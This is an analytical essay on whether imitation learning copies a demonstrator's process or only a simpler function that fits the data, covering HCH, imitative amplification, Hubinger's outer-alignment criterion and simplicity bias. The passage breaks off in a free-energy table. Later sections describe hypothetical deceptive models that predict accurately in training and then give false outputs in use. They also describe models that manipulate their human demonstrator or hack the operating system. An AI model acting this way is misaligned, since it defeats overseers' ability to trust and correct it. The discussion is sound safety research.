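# Whether imitation learning reproduces the imitated process or only a simple function that fits the data

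## What is the difference between copying a process and matching its outputs?

Imitation learning is machine learning in which a model learns to produce the outputs that a demonstrator would produce on the same inputs. The demonstrator can be a person, a program or another model. Engineers have used the method for self-driving cars, helicopter flight, robot control and game playing. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) explains that the method is appealing because people can often show the behaviour they want, such as a robot grasping an object, more easily than they can write a reward that would produce it. Much of machine learning is imitation, even when it isn't called that. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, pointed out that object recognition systems copy the people who labelled the images, translation systems copy translators and transcription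 systems copy transcribers.

A model that imitates a demonstrator well may not have copied the demonstrator's process. It may reach the same answers by different steps, and it may agree with the demonstrator on every example in the data but disagree elsewhere. Both differences matter for safe AI proposals that rely on an exact copy of a human.

### How a model learns to imitate

Imitation learning starts with a set of examples, each pairing an input with what the demonstrator did. For a driving model, an example might be a camera image and the angle at which a human driver held the wheel. The model is a large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Each setting of the parameters gives a function that maps inputs to outputs or to probabilities of outputs. Training starts from an arbitrary setting and computes a loss, a number that is high when the model's outputs fit the examples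 badly. A procedure called gradient descent then calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, shifts all of them a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

The usual loss comes from maximum likelihood, which *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) introduces with a coin that lands heads 17 times in 20 throws. If the chance of heads is p, the probability of that result is 1140 × p¹⁷ × (1 − p)³, which is largest at p = 0.85, so 0.85 is the best estimate. Hanada adds that values from about 0.7 to 0.95 are not too unlikely either, but a fair coin would give this result only about 0.1% of the time. Imitation learning applies the same rule to the demonstrator's choices, searching for the parameters that make those choices most probable. Taking the logarithm turns the long product of their probabilities into a sum, and putting a minus sign in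 front gives a loss to minimise.

The result is behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, which *Foundation Models for Decision Making* (2023) credits to work by Pomerleau in 1989. Write q(a | x) for the probability that the model assigns to output a on input x. The loss, in the form that *LM-GRASP* (2026) gives it, is then

L = average over the examples (x, a) of −log q(a | x).

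This is ordinary supervised learning, the kind used to train a model to sort pictures into cats and dogs, with the demonstrator's choices as the labels. The formula contains only the input and the choice, not how the demonstrator got from one to the other.

### What a perfect score fixes

Suppose that the demonstrator gives output a on input x with probability p(a | x), and that input x makes up a share d(x) of the training inputs. With unlimited data, the loss becomes

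L = Σₓ d(x) Σₐ p(a | x) × (−log q(a | x)).

Since −log q equals −log p plus log(p/q), the sum splits in two:

L = Σₓ d(x) H(x) + Σₓ d(x) D(x),

where H(x) = −Σₐ p(a | x) log p(a | x) and D(x) = Σₐ p(a | x) log[p(a | x) / q(a | x)].

H(x) is the demonstrator's entropy, which measures how unpredictable its choice is on that input. It does not depend on the model's probabilities q, so training cannot change it. D(x) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence) between the demonstrator's probabilities and the model's. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) notes that this divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are equal.

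If a person answers yes to a given input 70% of the time and no 30% of the time, the entropy of their answers is 0.611, using natural logarithms. A model that also assigns 70% to yes has an expected loss of 0.611, the lowest possible. A model that assigns 50% to yes has a loss of 0.693, and one that assigns 90% has a loss of 0.765. The excess over 0.611 is the divergence. So a model with the lowest possible expected loss is as uncertain as the demonstrator and gives each answer the same probability.

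The loss multiplies the divergence at each input, D(x), by d(x), the input's frequency in the training data. If an input never occurs in training, d(x) is zero and the model's behaviour there has no effect on the loss. *SequenceMatch* (2023) concludes that the loss leaves behaviour outside the data "essentially undetermined". The loss also barely constrains behaviour on rare inputs. If an input turns up once in a million examples and the model is badly wrong on it, with a divergence of 5, the loss rises by 0.000005.

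Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, showed in a small experiment that models with the same test loss can still behave differently on other inputs. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in current language models, on strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's. They then gave it beginnings that could never occur in such data, such as "abaa". Its completions still balanced the a's and b's in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 training runs. Two further models, trained with additional helpful or poisoned data, reached the same minimal test loss but balanced the letters at very different rates.

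The same paper shows that even when every possible input has some probability, closely matching a model's outputs does not guarantee matching its abilities. Reizinger and colleagues took a theoretical model that can learn a task from examples in its prompt and constructed a second model that gets the task wrong, even though its KL divergence from the first can be made arbitrarily small. The construction is artificial, and trained language models do have this ability, but the result shows that we cannot infer the ability from a low loss alone.

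A perfect score must also be attainable, which requires that some setting of the parameters give the demonstrator's true function. This condition is called realizability. When it holds, behavioural cloning has fairly strong theoretical guarantees. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) restates one from Foster and colleagues. Given n example sequences and a finite class of N candidate models, the squared Hellinger distance (another measure of how far two distributions differ) between the model's sequences and the demonstrator's is at most 2 log(N/δ)/n, with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound does not depend on the length of the sequences, but if realizability fails, the error can grow with length.

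When an imitator acts in sequence, its actions affect which inputs it gets next. An imitator with a 1% chance of a wrong move at each step has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 steps, and after a wrong move it may face a situation that no example covers. The Stanford AI Lab's introduction to the field gives the case of a car that drifts off the expert's path and crashes because no example showed how to get back. One remedy is to ask the demonstrator what it would do in the situations the imitator reaches. The loss then constrains the imitator's outputs on more inputs, but still not on the rest.

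### Three grades of copy

"Copy" can mean at least three things, which are often confused. A model matches the data if it gives the demonstrator's outputs (or output probabilities) on the training inputs. It matches the function if it does so on every input, including those absent from training. It matches the process if it also produces those outputs through the same steps and internal states.

A toy program illustrates the difference. It takes a positive whole number n and returns 0 if n is a multiple of 1,001. Otherwise, it adds the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time and returns the total. The training examples give its output for every n from 1 to 1,000, so none of them shows the exception.

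| Candidate | Fits all 1,000 examples | Output at n = 1,001 | Same function | Same process |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lookup table of 1,000 stored answers | yes | none | no | no |
| Formula n(n + 1)/2 | yes | 501,501 | no | no |
| Loop without the check for 1,001 | yes | 501,501 | no | in part |
| Check for 1,001, then the formula | yes | 0 | yes | in part |
| The original program | yes | 0 | yes | yes |

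All five have a perfect score. The lookup table has no outputs for inputs above 1,000. The formula returns 501,501 at 1,001, where the program returns 0, then agrees with the program from 1,002 to 2,001 and is wrong again at 2,002. In the long run it is correct on 1,000 of every 1,001 inputs, so someone who tested it on 100 numbers drawn at random from a very large range would have only about a 10% chance of hitting an exception. More examples from 1 to 1,000 would not rule out the formula, but a single example at 1,001 would. Neural network training tends to favour simple functions among those that fit, and in this case the simple function lacks the exception.

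The check followed by the formula computes exactly the same function as the original, which is enough for many purposes, but it has no loop. When n is a million, the original does a million additions and passes through a million intermediate totals, while the formula takes one addition, one multiplication and one division whatever n is. A programmer can also make the original add squares by changing one line in the loop, but would have to replace the formula. Similarly, Reizinger and colleagues point out that neural networks with different parameters can compute the same function, and so get the same test score, yet respond differently to further training. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs pairs of models with nearly the same output probabilities but highly dissimilar internal representations.

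Whether two processes are the same depends on the level of description. If the original program runs on two different computers, a programmer would call it the same process, while an engineer watching the transistors would see two different ones. A loop that counted down from n would have the same structure as the original but different intermediate totals. So a claim that an imitator has copied a process is incomplete without saying which steps must match.

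### Moore's sealed machines and Block's conversation table

Both gaps, from data to function and from function to process, were known before modern machine learning. Edward Moore, in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), considered a sealed box with a finite number of internal states. An experimenter feeds it symbols and writes down the symbols that come out. Moore proved that for any finite experiment, there are other machines that would have produced the same record but would behave differently from the first in some further experiment. This is because a machine with enough states can count the inputs and change its behaviour just after the experiment ends, much like the exception at 1,001.

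Moore also showed that if the experimenter knows a limit on the machine's number of states, and knows that it can always get from any state to any other, then some finite experiment settles how it will behave from then on. Data alone, without this prior knowledge, cannot settle it. Even with that knowledge, two machines that behave identically but differ inside cannot be told apart from outside.

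The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), uses this last possibility to argue about intelligence. He imagines the huge but finite set of conversations that two parties could type in an hour. Programmers pick out all those in which one party's contributions are sensible, perhaps by asking what a particular person would say, and store them on tape. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that start with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each further remark, it searches again for conversations that match everything so far. The machine replies sensibly to anything, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking. Whether behaviour is intelligent therefore depends partly on what produces it. Block does not require the process to resemble a human one, and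 is willing to call Martians with quite different psychology intelligent.

Block's own calculation suggests that nobody could build the machine. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, the tape would need to hold 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He argues that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because he is refuting a claim about the concept of intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, accepts that the machine is unintelligent but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal process.

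Block's machine uses a different process from Aunt Bertha's whether or not it counts as intelligent, so that question need not be settled for imitation learning. The objection about the machine's size matters more here than it did to Block. A model with a limited number of parameters cannot store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, so an imitator that converses well on unforeseen topics has to compute its replies in some more compact way. This rules out the giant table, but the imitator could still use any compact method that gives suitable replies, including one quite unlike a person's. Block thought that a modest number of stored conversations plus a bag of tricks might do as well as most people.

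### Where language models fit

Pretraining, the first and largest stage in training a language model, is imitation in this sense. The model sees a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. As Rohatgi and colleagues explain, this is a special case of behavioural cloning in which the text so far is the input and the next token is the demonstrator's choice. The demonstrator is everyone whose writing is in the data. After any passage in the data, a model with a perfect score would assign probabilities that match how often those writers follow it with each token.

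Training on sample answers written by people is also imitation, as is distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. In reinforcement learning, which developers commonly apply after pretraining, the model instead produces its own outputs, a reward function scores them, and training raises the probability of those that score well. Because a reward replaces the demonstrator, the loss no longer splits into the demonstrator's entropy and a divergence from the demonstrator, and the best-scoring output may be one that no person would have written. Arguments that start from a perfect imitator apply to a pretrained model, or to one that has since learned only from further demonstrations, but extending them to a model that has also gone through reinforcement learning requires showing that this training preserved the imitation.

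## Why would a safety proposal need an exact copy?

Some proposals for safe AI start from a person whom we already trust. The argument runs:

1. This person is acceptably safe. Given the work we have in mind, they would not do anything disastrous.
2. An exact imitation of a person has that person's properties.
3. Therefore, an exact imitation of this person is acceptably safe.

The first premise is about a particular person doing particular work. Someone who gives sound advice in an office might not do so if they had a million copies of themselves and controlled a power grid. Nobody has ever been in that position, so the premise becomes less certain as the work moves further from ordinary human life.

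The second premise only has to hold for the properties that make the person safe. It would be false if it covered every property, since a program does not need oxygen. If the relevant properties only concern what the person would say or do, a model that matches the person's function on every input has them too. The model must also match at least part of the process if safety depends on how it arrives at its answers.

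Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher pessimistic about most plans for aligning AI, found this argument attractive. In 2018 he criticised Christiano's amplification scheme but singled out exact imitation as its most interesting idea. He was willing to grant the first premise for a few people, including Christiano, whom he would trust with enormous power and expect to give it back.

### The X-and-only-X problem

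Yudkowsky's reason was a weakness in training a model on scores. Suppose that developers want an AI to write a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can easily turn this property, X, into a loss by running each program, checking that the cube is solved and counting the moves. But they also want the program to do nothing else. In Yudkowsky's example, a program solves the cube while changing the computer's memory in a pattern that sends out mobile phone signals. It gets the same score as a program that only solves the cube. The developers could add a test for radio signals, but they would need another test for every other hidden behavior, including those that nobody has thought of. Yudkowsky called this the "X-and-only-X" problem.

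An exact imitator avoids the problem without any of these tests because it gives every possible program the same probability as the person does. If the person would never write a cube solver with a hidden transmitter, the imitator wouldn't either.

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build such an imitator in time to be useful. He argued that imitating something exactly is harder than outperforming it. Beating the Go master Shusaku is easier than playing so much like him that a scholar could not tell the difference, and a person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. Copying a human exactly requires a model class that contains something equivalent to a whole human brain, which is the realizability condition again. Yudkowsky thought that any system able to learn such a copy would already be a superintelligence, so developers would have to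 trust a dangerous system before they had the safe imitator. This objection does not refute the three-line argument, but it makes the argument much less useful.

### From one person to a tree of people

The simplest proposal is to imitate people directly and run many copies. In one version, a group of people live in a house with a computer. Researchers show them text, images and recordings, log everything they type and train a model to predict it. Many copies of the trained model could run at once, faster than human thought, but each copy could still do only what the group could do.

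In 2016, Christiano suggested going further by imitating a person who has help. In his example, Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult more copies, and so on. Christiano named this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". He considered it his best precise definition of a person's enlightened judgement, although he said it had plenty of problems.

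Here is a small example, with each Hugh's answer after the arrow:

- Over 30 years, is it cheaper to repair the town's bridge or replace it? → Repair it, which saves £600,000.
  - What would repairs cost over 30 years? → £1.2 million
    - How many repairs would the bridge need? → 6
    - What does one repair cost? → £200,000
  - What would a new bridge cost over 30 years? → £1.8 million
    - What would it cost to build? → £1.5 million
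    - What would upkeep cost? → £300,000

This tree contains seven Hughs, and none of them does more than find a figure or combine two answers. Harder questions would need far more people than anyone could hire. Imitative amplification therefore trains a model to give the tree's answers. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes it using Amp(M), which stands for a human answering a question with access to a model M. One way to run it is as follows:

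1. Train a model M₀ to imitate Hugh answering on his own. It can answer the four questions at the bottom of the tree.
2. Give Hugh access to M₀. To find the cost of repairs, he asks M₀ for the number of repairs and the price of each, then multiplies. This combination of Hugh and M₀ is Amp(M₀).
3. Train M₁ to imitate Amp(M₀), so that it gives the cost of repairs without Hugh.
4. Give Hugh access to M₁. He can now answer the question at the top, and M₂ learns to imitate him doing so.
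5. Repeat with harder questions.

If every imitation is exact, M₁₀ gives the same answers as a tree of people with ten levels below the top. If each person above the bottom level asks three questions, the tree contains 1 + 3 + 3² + … + 3¹⁰ = 88,573 people, but a user runs only one model. If another round would not change the model M, then M = Amp(M), and this fixed point is HCH. Hubinger says training reaches HCH only in the limit of infinite data, model size and training time.

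Each round passes on only the answers, so M₂ can give the right answer about the bridge without containing anything like seven people. Hubinger says that the model has to compress what its targets do for training to be practical. If M₁₀ went through the same steps as 88,573 people, it would save little computation compared with running the tree. To save computation, then, the scheme aims to copy the tree's function but not its process.

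### Why Hubinger preferred imitation

Hubinger compared imitation with other ways of training a model by asking what a perfectly trained model would be like. He called a loss function "outer aligned at optimum" if every model that reaches the lowest possible loss is aligned with our goals, meaning that it is at least trying to do what we want. Finnveden examines this definition in *prediction can be outer aligned at optimum*. An aligned model can still make honest mistakes. Hubinger counted HCH as aligned even though it would make some, as people do.

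No real model reaches L*, so it isn't obvious why its properties should matter. Hubinger answered that developers keep using a loss function as their models improve. A loss that works well for weak models may fail for stronger ones, which can lower it further in ways nobody intended. If the models with the lowest possible loss are safe, the loss at least doesn't fail at that extreme, although he accepted that training could still go wrong on the way there.

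Imitation does well on this test because we know its optimum is HCH, which Hubinger describes as "effectively a massive tree of humans consulting each other to answer questions". We can choose the people and give them instructions, and we have some idea of how people behave.

He contrasted this with approval-based amplification, which trains the model to give answers that a human with access to the model would approve of. When Hubinger expanded the training steps, he got a different tree, in which a model maximises the approval of a human, who consults an older model that maximised the approval of another human, and so on. The optimum therefore need not be the answer HCH would most approve of. Any of these models might have learned to win approval with answers that only sound good. The scheme leads back to HCH if the human writes an answer first and then scores the model only on how close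 it came to that answer. Hubinger was sceptical of this fix because seeing the model's answer could change the human's mind about the question.

In debate, a model argues against a copy of itself in front of a human judge. The optimal debater takes whichever position is most likely to win. Hubinger considers it an open question whether that position is the honest one, since a true claim that needs an argument with many parts may be harder to defend than a simple false claim. To know whether debate is safe with optimal debaters, we would have to predict how people respond to superhuman arguments.

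This predictability may come with a loss of ability. Hubinger accepts that models trained on approval could produce ideas no human would have had, and that people often find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. If hard problems need flashes of insight that a tree of people cannot reproduce by splitting up questions, HCH will not solve them.

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner objects to treating a reward purely as an encoding of what we want. He compares a loss to a chisel because it shapes the model during training, and argues that the usual view overlooks how this shaping works. He adds that people did not get their values by becoming aligned with a robust grading procedure. If he is right, we may learn little about the model that training produces from knowing which model would minimize the loss.

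### What "optimal" has to mean

The definition also needs to specify which inputs count. If only the training examples do, even a lookup table counts as optimal. Hubinger's revised definition, in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, refers to perfect training and infinite data. A footnote explains that the model must have optimal loss on every data point it ever encounters, including in use. An optimal imitator in this sense is an exact copy on all of those inputs.

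Finnveden uses this strict meaning to challenge one of Hubinger's comparisons. Hubinger had argued that a perfect predictor of other kinds of data, such as scientific data, might not be outer aligned, because Christiano had suggested that some very good predictors might contain deceptive agents. Such an agent would predict accurately for a while to gain influence, then use that influence by giving false predictions. Finnveden points out that imitating a person means predicting what they will do and then doing it, so the argument applies equally to imitation.

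Finnveden thinks both pass the test. A deceptive agent must give a worse prediction at some point to gain anything, and a model that does so is not optimal on all the data it receives. But this doesn't help developers much, because a deceptive model could match the demonstrator throughout training and testing and fail only in use. In a comment on Finnveden's essay, Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, said he disliked the definition partly because it is hard to say which distribution of inputs it should cover.

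With an ordinary demonstrator, the model cannot change the entropy part of the loss, which comes from the demonstrator's own unpredictability. In imitative amplification, however, the demonstrator is a human who consults the model, so the model's answers can make that human more or less predictable. Hubinger notes that a model which chose its outputs for their consequences might give simpler, less useful answers to make the human more predictable. Suppose Hugh would normally answer yes to a question 70% of the time, but slightly wrong answers from the model make him say yes every time. The lowest possible loss on that question then falls from 0.611 to zero. If this lowers the total loss by more than the wrong answers raise it, the model has a lower total loss than HCH.

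HCH is therefore the optimum only if the human's answers are fixed targets in each round and the model is scored on one question at a time. Hubinger calls a model "myopic" if it chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH, rather than by the output's consequences.

### Harm that never appears in the answer

One critic replied to Hubinger that no loss function is outer aligned at optimum if it depends only on a model's outputs. For any optimal model M, one could build a model M′ that gives the same answer to every question but first hacks the operating system, or simulates a mind and makes it suffer. M′ has the same loss as M, so it is also optimal, but it isn't aligned. The critic later conceded that the objection might not apply to a loss that included something besides outputs, such as a penalty on the model's parameters.

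Hubinger answered that everything that leaves a model by any channel should count as its output. On this view, a model that hacks the operating system produces a different output from one that doesn't, so M and M′ are different functions.

The reply works for hacking in principle, but it makes exact imitation harder to define. A person typing an answer does nothing that corresponds to writing to a computer's memory, so the examples do not show what a faithful imitator should do there. The designers would have to add a target, such as "change nothing", and find a way to measure it. This is close to the original problem of the cube solver with the hidden transmitter, except that the imitator is now the program that might transmit. Finnveden prefers to leave such side channels out of the definition, which keeps it simple, but someone still has to secure the hardware and software by other means.

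Hubinger's reply also doesn't address the simulated mind, which could suffer without any effect outside the model. No description of the outputs can rule this out, so if such suffering matters morally, the safety argument needs some knowledge of the process.

### Safe people in an unsafe tree

Yudkowsky's main objection to amplification was that a system made of good people need not be good. If many kind people each carry out one small step of a computer program by hand, and none of them understands what the program does, their kindness doesn't affect its results. He asked how people who know only arithmetic, and who each work for one day, could together invent Hessian-free optimisation, an advanced method for training neural networks. He suspected that they could do so only by running a larger program that they didn't understand, and that program might have aims of its own.

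Other critics pointed out that human societies often do things that no sensible individual would choose. They also noted that a single misleading argument could corrupt one person in the tree, who would then pass it on. Rare failures matter because the tree is so large. If each of 88,573 people has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a corrupted answer, the tree will contain about nine such answers on average, and the chance of at least one is over 99.9%. Whether these answers do harm depends on how well other people in the tree check them.

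Hubinger replied that HCH is just a group of people, whom we can instruct not to run arbitrary programs. He hoped that people would then do all the optimisation, so ideas would not take over the tree merely because they spread well. If the instructions left the tree too weak to solve hard problems, he counted that as a failure of competitiveness, not alignment. A critic answered that by this standard anyone could make HCH safe by telling it to answer only arithmetic questions. Hubinger accepted the point and now claimed that, with real people and careful instructions, HCH is more likely to be too weak than unsafe.

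This is a judgement about a system that nobody has built. Christiano agreed that the dispute depends on whether people can split hard problems into parts without losing sight of the whole. He accepted that safe parts do not guarantee a safe whole, but he thought that danger comes from particular kinds of optimisation, which a careful way of combining people could avoid. He hoped to settle the question by experiment. More accurate imitation would not help here, because an exact copy of an unsafe tree is also unsafe.

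### Function or process

| Proposal | What the model must match | What a match leaves unsettled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitate people directly | Their outputs on every input met in use | Whether they are safe in new conditions; harm during computation |
| Imitative amplification | In every round, the answers of a human with access to the model | Whether the tree is safe as a whole; harm during computation |
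| Approval-based amplification | No demonstrator | Whether the answers that win approval are good |
| Debate | No demonstrator | Whether honest arguments win |

Both imitation proposals need the model to match the function of what it imitates, but not the process, as long as only the answers matter. However, Hubinger trusts HCH because people do all the thinking in it, which is a fact about its process. A model that matches HCH's function gives the same answers, so they are as safe as HCH's, even though people no longer do the thinking. If the match fails on some input, the model's answer there depends on its own process, and HCH's good design gives no assurance about it.

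In his replies to Yudkowsky, Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would avoid the X-and-only-X problem, but he thought it implausible and said his approach did not depend on it. He expected the imitations to make many mistakes, and hoped that other safeguards, such as having a more capable system inspect the model, would keep those mistakes from being dangerous. According to one account of his correspondence, he also saw a problem with imitation in later rounds, when a human using a strong enough model may become more capable than anything in the model class. Realizability then fails, and training the model to be as close as possible to HCH gives good results only if "close" is defined in a sophisticated way.

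## Which of the functions that fit the data does training find?

When many functions fit the training data equally well, the one a network learns depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of the network and its training method to reach some functions more often than others. Hubinger has argued for years that this bias leads to simple functions rather than the demonstrator's own, so the network may not match the demonstrator where the data has gaps. On this view, simple mechanisms have broad basins, connected regions of parameter space where the loss stays low, and training is more likely to end up in a broad basin than a narrow one.

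### Hubinger's argument

Hubinger set out an early version of this argument in December 2019. *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”* discusses how a network's error on new data changes as developers enlarge it. The error first falls, then rises until the network is just large enough to fit every training example, then falls again. Hubinger's explanation is that a network at the peak may have only one realistic way to fit all the examples, so training has to find that one, even if it is convoluted. A larger network can fit the same examples in many ways, and training picks a simple one. For the cause of this bias, he cited a proposal by Keskar and colleagues that gradient descent jumps out of narrow minima and settles only in broad ones, but he wrote that nobody really understood the bias yet.

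In a follow-up, *Inductive biases stick around*, Hubinger answered the objection that the bias will stop mattering as datasets grow. Bayesian statistics partly supports this objection, since enough data overwhelm any prior belief that doesn't rule out the truth. Hubinger replied that networks are growing too. Once a network fits all its data, any further improvement must come from the bias, so a larger network can compute a simpler function than a smaller one. One commenter noted that the bias does matter less if the data grow while the network stays the same size. Another said that the second fall in error appears only when developers train for far longer than they need to, which makes it weaker evidence about ordinary training.

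In a later talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger borrowed an example from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. A model learns to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another, so sorting by colour and sorting by shape both fit the training data perfectly. According to Hubinger, when the model later sees the shapes with their colours swapped, it always sorts by colour, because a colour detector is easier to build through gradient descent.

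Hubinger calls a network "simple" if, roughly, its algorithm could be written as a short program. He told the podcast AXRP (2021) that the bias toward simplicity has to act on a model's internals, because models that fit the data equally well behave identically in training.

### Why simple functions take up more room

A network with only two parameters, u and v, can show how this could work. It multiplies a positive input by u, replaces the result with zero if it is negative (a step called a rectifier, common in real networks), and multiplies by v. Suppose we draw u and v at random between −1 and 1. Half the time u is negative, so the network outputs zero on every positive input, whatever v is. The network multiplies its input by 0.5, give or take 0.01, only when u is positive and uv is between 0.49 and 0.51, which happens in about 0.35% of draws. It is therefore over 140 times more likely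 to output a constant zero than to roughly halve its input, because v can take any value when the output is zero.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, applied a general version of this idea to neural networks. Let P(f) be the probability that a network with random parameters computes the function f, and let K(f) be an estimate of f's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. Then

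P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b depend on the network but not on f. If a = 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability that f can have, and 20 extra bits divide it by about a million.

A probable function has a short description if the network is easy to describe. Suppose we list all the functions a network can compute, starting with the most probable. A function with probability 1/1,000 must be among the first 1,000, so we can identify it by describing the network and giving the function's position in the list, which takes about 10 bits. If the description of the network is short, the function's shortest description can't be much longer than 10 bits. The argument also requires that many parameter settings give the same function, which is true of neural networks.

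The bound is only an upper limit. A simple function's probability can be far below it, and it doesn't prove that any particular network is biased. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore measured the bias in a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. Seven such inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. They sampled up to ten billion random parameter settings, without any training, and counted how often each function came up. They estimated each function's complexity by how far a compression method could shorten the list of its 128 outputs.

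Every function that came up often was simple. The frequencies fit a curve on which the most common function has a probability of about 1% and the rarest is about 39 orders of magnitude less likely. Most of that range is extrapolation, since ten billion draws can only cover about ten orders of magnitude. There was also a strong link between probability and simplicity in a larger image network, with 1,000 photographs as the inputs.

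Complex functions far outnumber simple ones, so a random network may not usually compute a simple function. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so 20 extra bits give about a million times as many. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, found that in the small yes-or-no network, the higher probability of each simple function and the greater number of complex ones nearly cancel. A random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any level of complexity, but at high levels that probability is spread over far more functions.

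The training data then remove the functions that don't fit. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. If it is wrong on 1% of inputs, it fits 100 examples 37% of the time, but fits 1,000 only 0.004% of the time.

Mingard and colleagues tested whether the bias was responsible for good performance by changing its strength. They replaced the rectifier with a smooth curve, because networks with such a curve have a weaker bias towards simplicity when their initial parameters are more spread out. For each of several target functions, they trained 1,000 networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set. Networks with the strong bias made far fewer errors on simple targets than those with the weak bias, but both kinds did badly on very complex targets. A learner that picked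 at random among all the functions that fit did no better than guessing.

Mingard and colleagues estimated that even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function. But complex functions were so numerous that the networks still usually learned something more complex than the target. With the strong bias, the most common result was typically simpler than the target. If the target is a demonstrator, the most common imitator under the strong bias is a simplified version that agrees with the demonstrator on every example shown.

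The team also tried banning functions above a chosen level of complexity. Raising the limit beyond the target's complexity made little difference to the strongly biased networks. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) calls this kind of preference a soft inductive bias, because the network can represent complicated functions but favours simpler ones that fit. It argues that other kinds of model behave the same way. So even when a network can represent the demonstrator's function, training may not find it.

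### Does gradient descent choose like random sampling?

Developers train large networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a small random batch of examples. Drawing random parameters until some fit the data would take far too long. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested whether SGD reaches each function about as often as random drawing would if one kept only the draws that fit the data. The distribution of those draws is the Bayesian posterior.

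They trained networks on 10,000 images of handwritten digits to tell odd digits from even ones, then tested them on 100 other images. They counted two networks as computing the same function if they gave the same answers on all 100 test images, so there were 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units a million times, stopping each run as soon as it fit all the training images. They also approximated the posterior by treating the network as infinitely wide, and drew a million samples from this approximation.

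Both methods found the same 913 functions, which accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. A few tens of functions made up 90% of each method's results. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. Mingard and colleagues found similar, though sometimes looser, agreement between the methods when they used film reviews, pictures of clothing, other types of network and several variants of SGD. They concluded that most of the bias is already in the network before training begins. Changes to the batch size, learning rate or variant of SGD had smaller effects.

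This is good evidence that volume matters in practice, but it leaves open what happens on unusual inputs. The 100 test images came from the same collection as the training images, so two networks that counted as the same function in the experiment could still give different outputs on any other input.

There are also theoretical reasons to expect some mismatch. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that SGD behaves like a method for sampling from a Bayesian posterior if its random noise is equally strong in every direction and everywhere in parameter space, and if the learning rate and batch size give that noise the right overall strength. These conditions are idealised, so the agreement in the digit experiment is an empirical finding that might not carry over to other networks.

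### When a shortcut beats the true process

All the functions in those experiments fit the training data perfectly. When the loss measures degrees of fit, a simple function can beat a complex one that fits slightly better. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, describes this trade-off for Bayesian learning.

The theory measures breadth by the learning coefficient, λ, which is lower for broader basins. For a given minimum of the loss, V(ε) is the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is at most ε higher. As *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) explains, V(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε^λ as ε approaches zero, apart from a logarithmic factor. Halving ε therefore divides the volume by about a million if λ is 20, and by about 10³⁰ if λ is 100.

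In a classical statistical model with d parameters, the loss around a minimum is shaped like a bowl. The part of the bowl below height ε has a radius proportional to √ε and a volume proportional to ε^(d/2), so the learning coefficient λ is d/2. Neural networks usually have a lower coefficient because some changes to the parameters leave the function unchanged. The two-parameter network, for example, returns its input unchanged for all positive u and v with uv = 1. These settings form a curve, and the settings with a loss below ε form a strip around it with a width proportional to √ε, so the learning coefficient is 1/2, compared with 1 for a two-dimensional bowl.

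To compare basins, we need the total weight that the posterior gives to each. With n examples, it weights a parameter setting by e^(−nL), where L is the average loss. Settings whose loss is more than about 1/n above the minimum contribute little, and the remaining ones have a volume of about (1/n)^λ. The weight of the basin is therefore about e^(−nL) × n^(−λ), where L is now the loss at the minimum. Taking the logarithm and changing the sign gives the free energy,

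F ≈ nL + λ log n.

The basin with the lowest free energy has the highest probability. Watanabe's full formula has further terms, but they grow much more slowly with n.

Suppose that a network can imitate a demonstrator in two ways. A shortcut has a loss of 0.01 and a learning coefficient of 20. The demonstrator's true process has a loss of 0 but a learning coefficient of 100. Here the loss excludes the demonstrator's own entropy, which is the same for both. I.e. with natural logarithms:

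| Examples | Free energy of shortcut | Free energy of true process | More probable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 148 | 691 | Shortcut |
| 10,000 | 284 | 921 | Shortcut |
| 91,383 | 1,142 | 1,142 | About equal |
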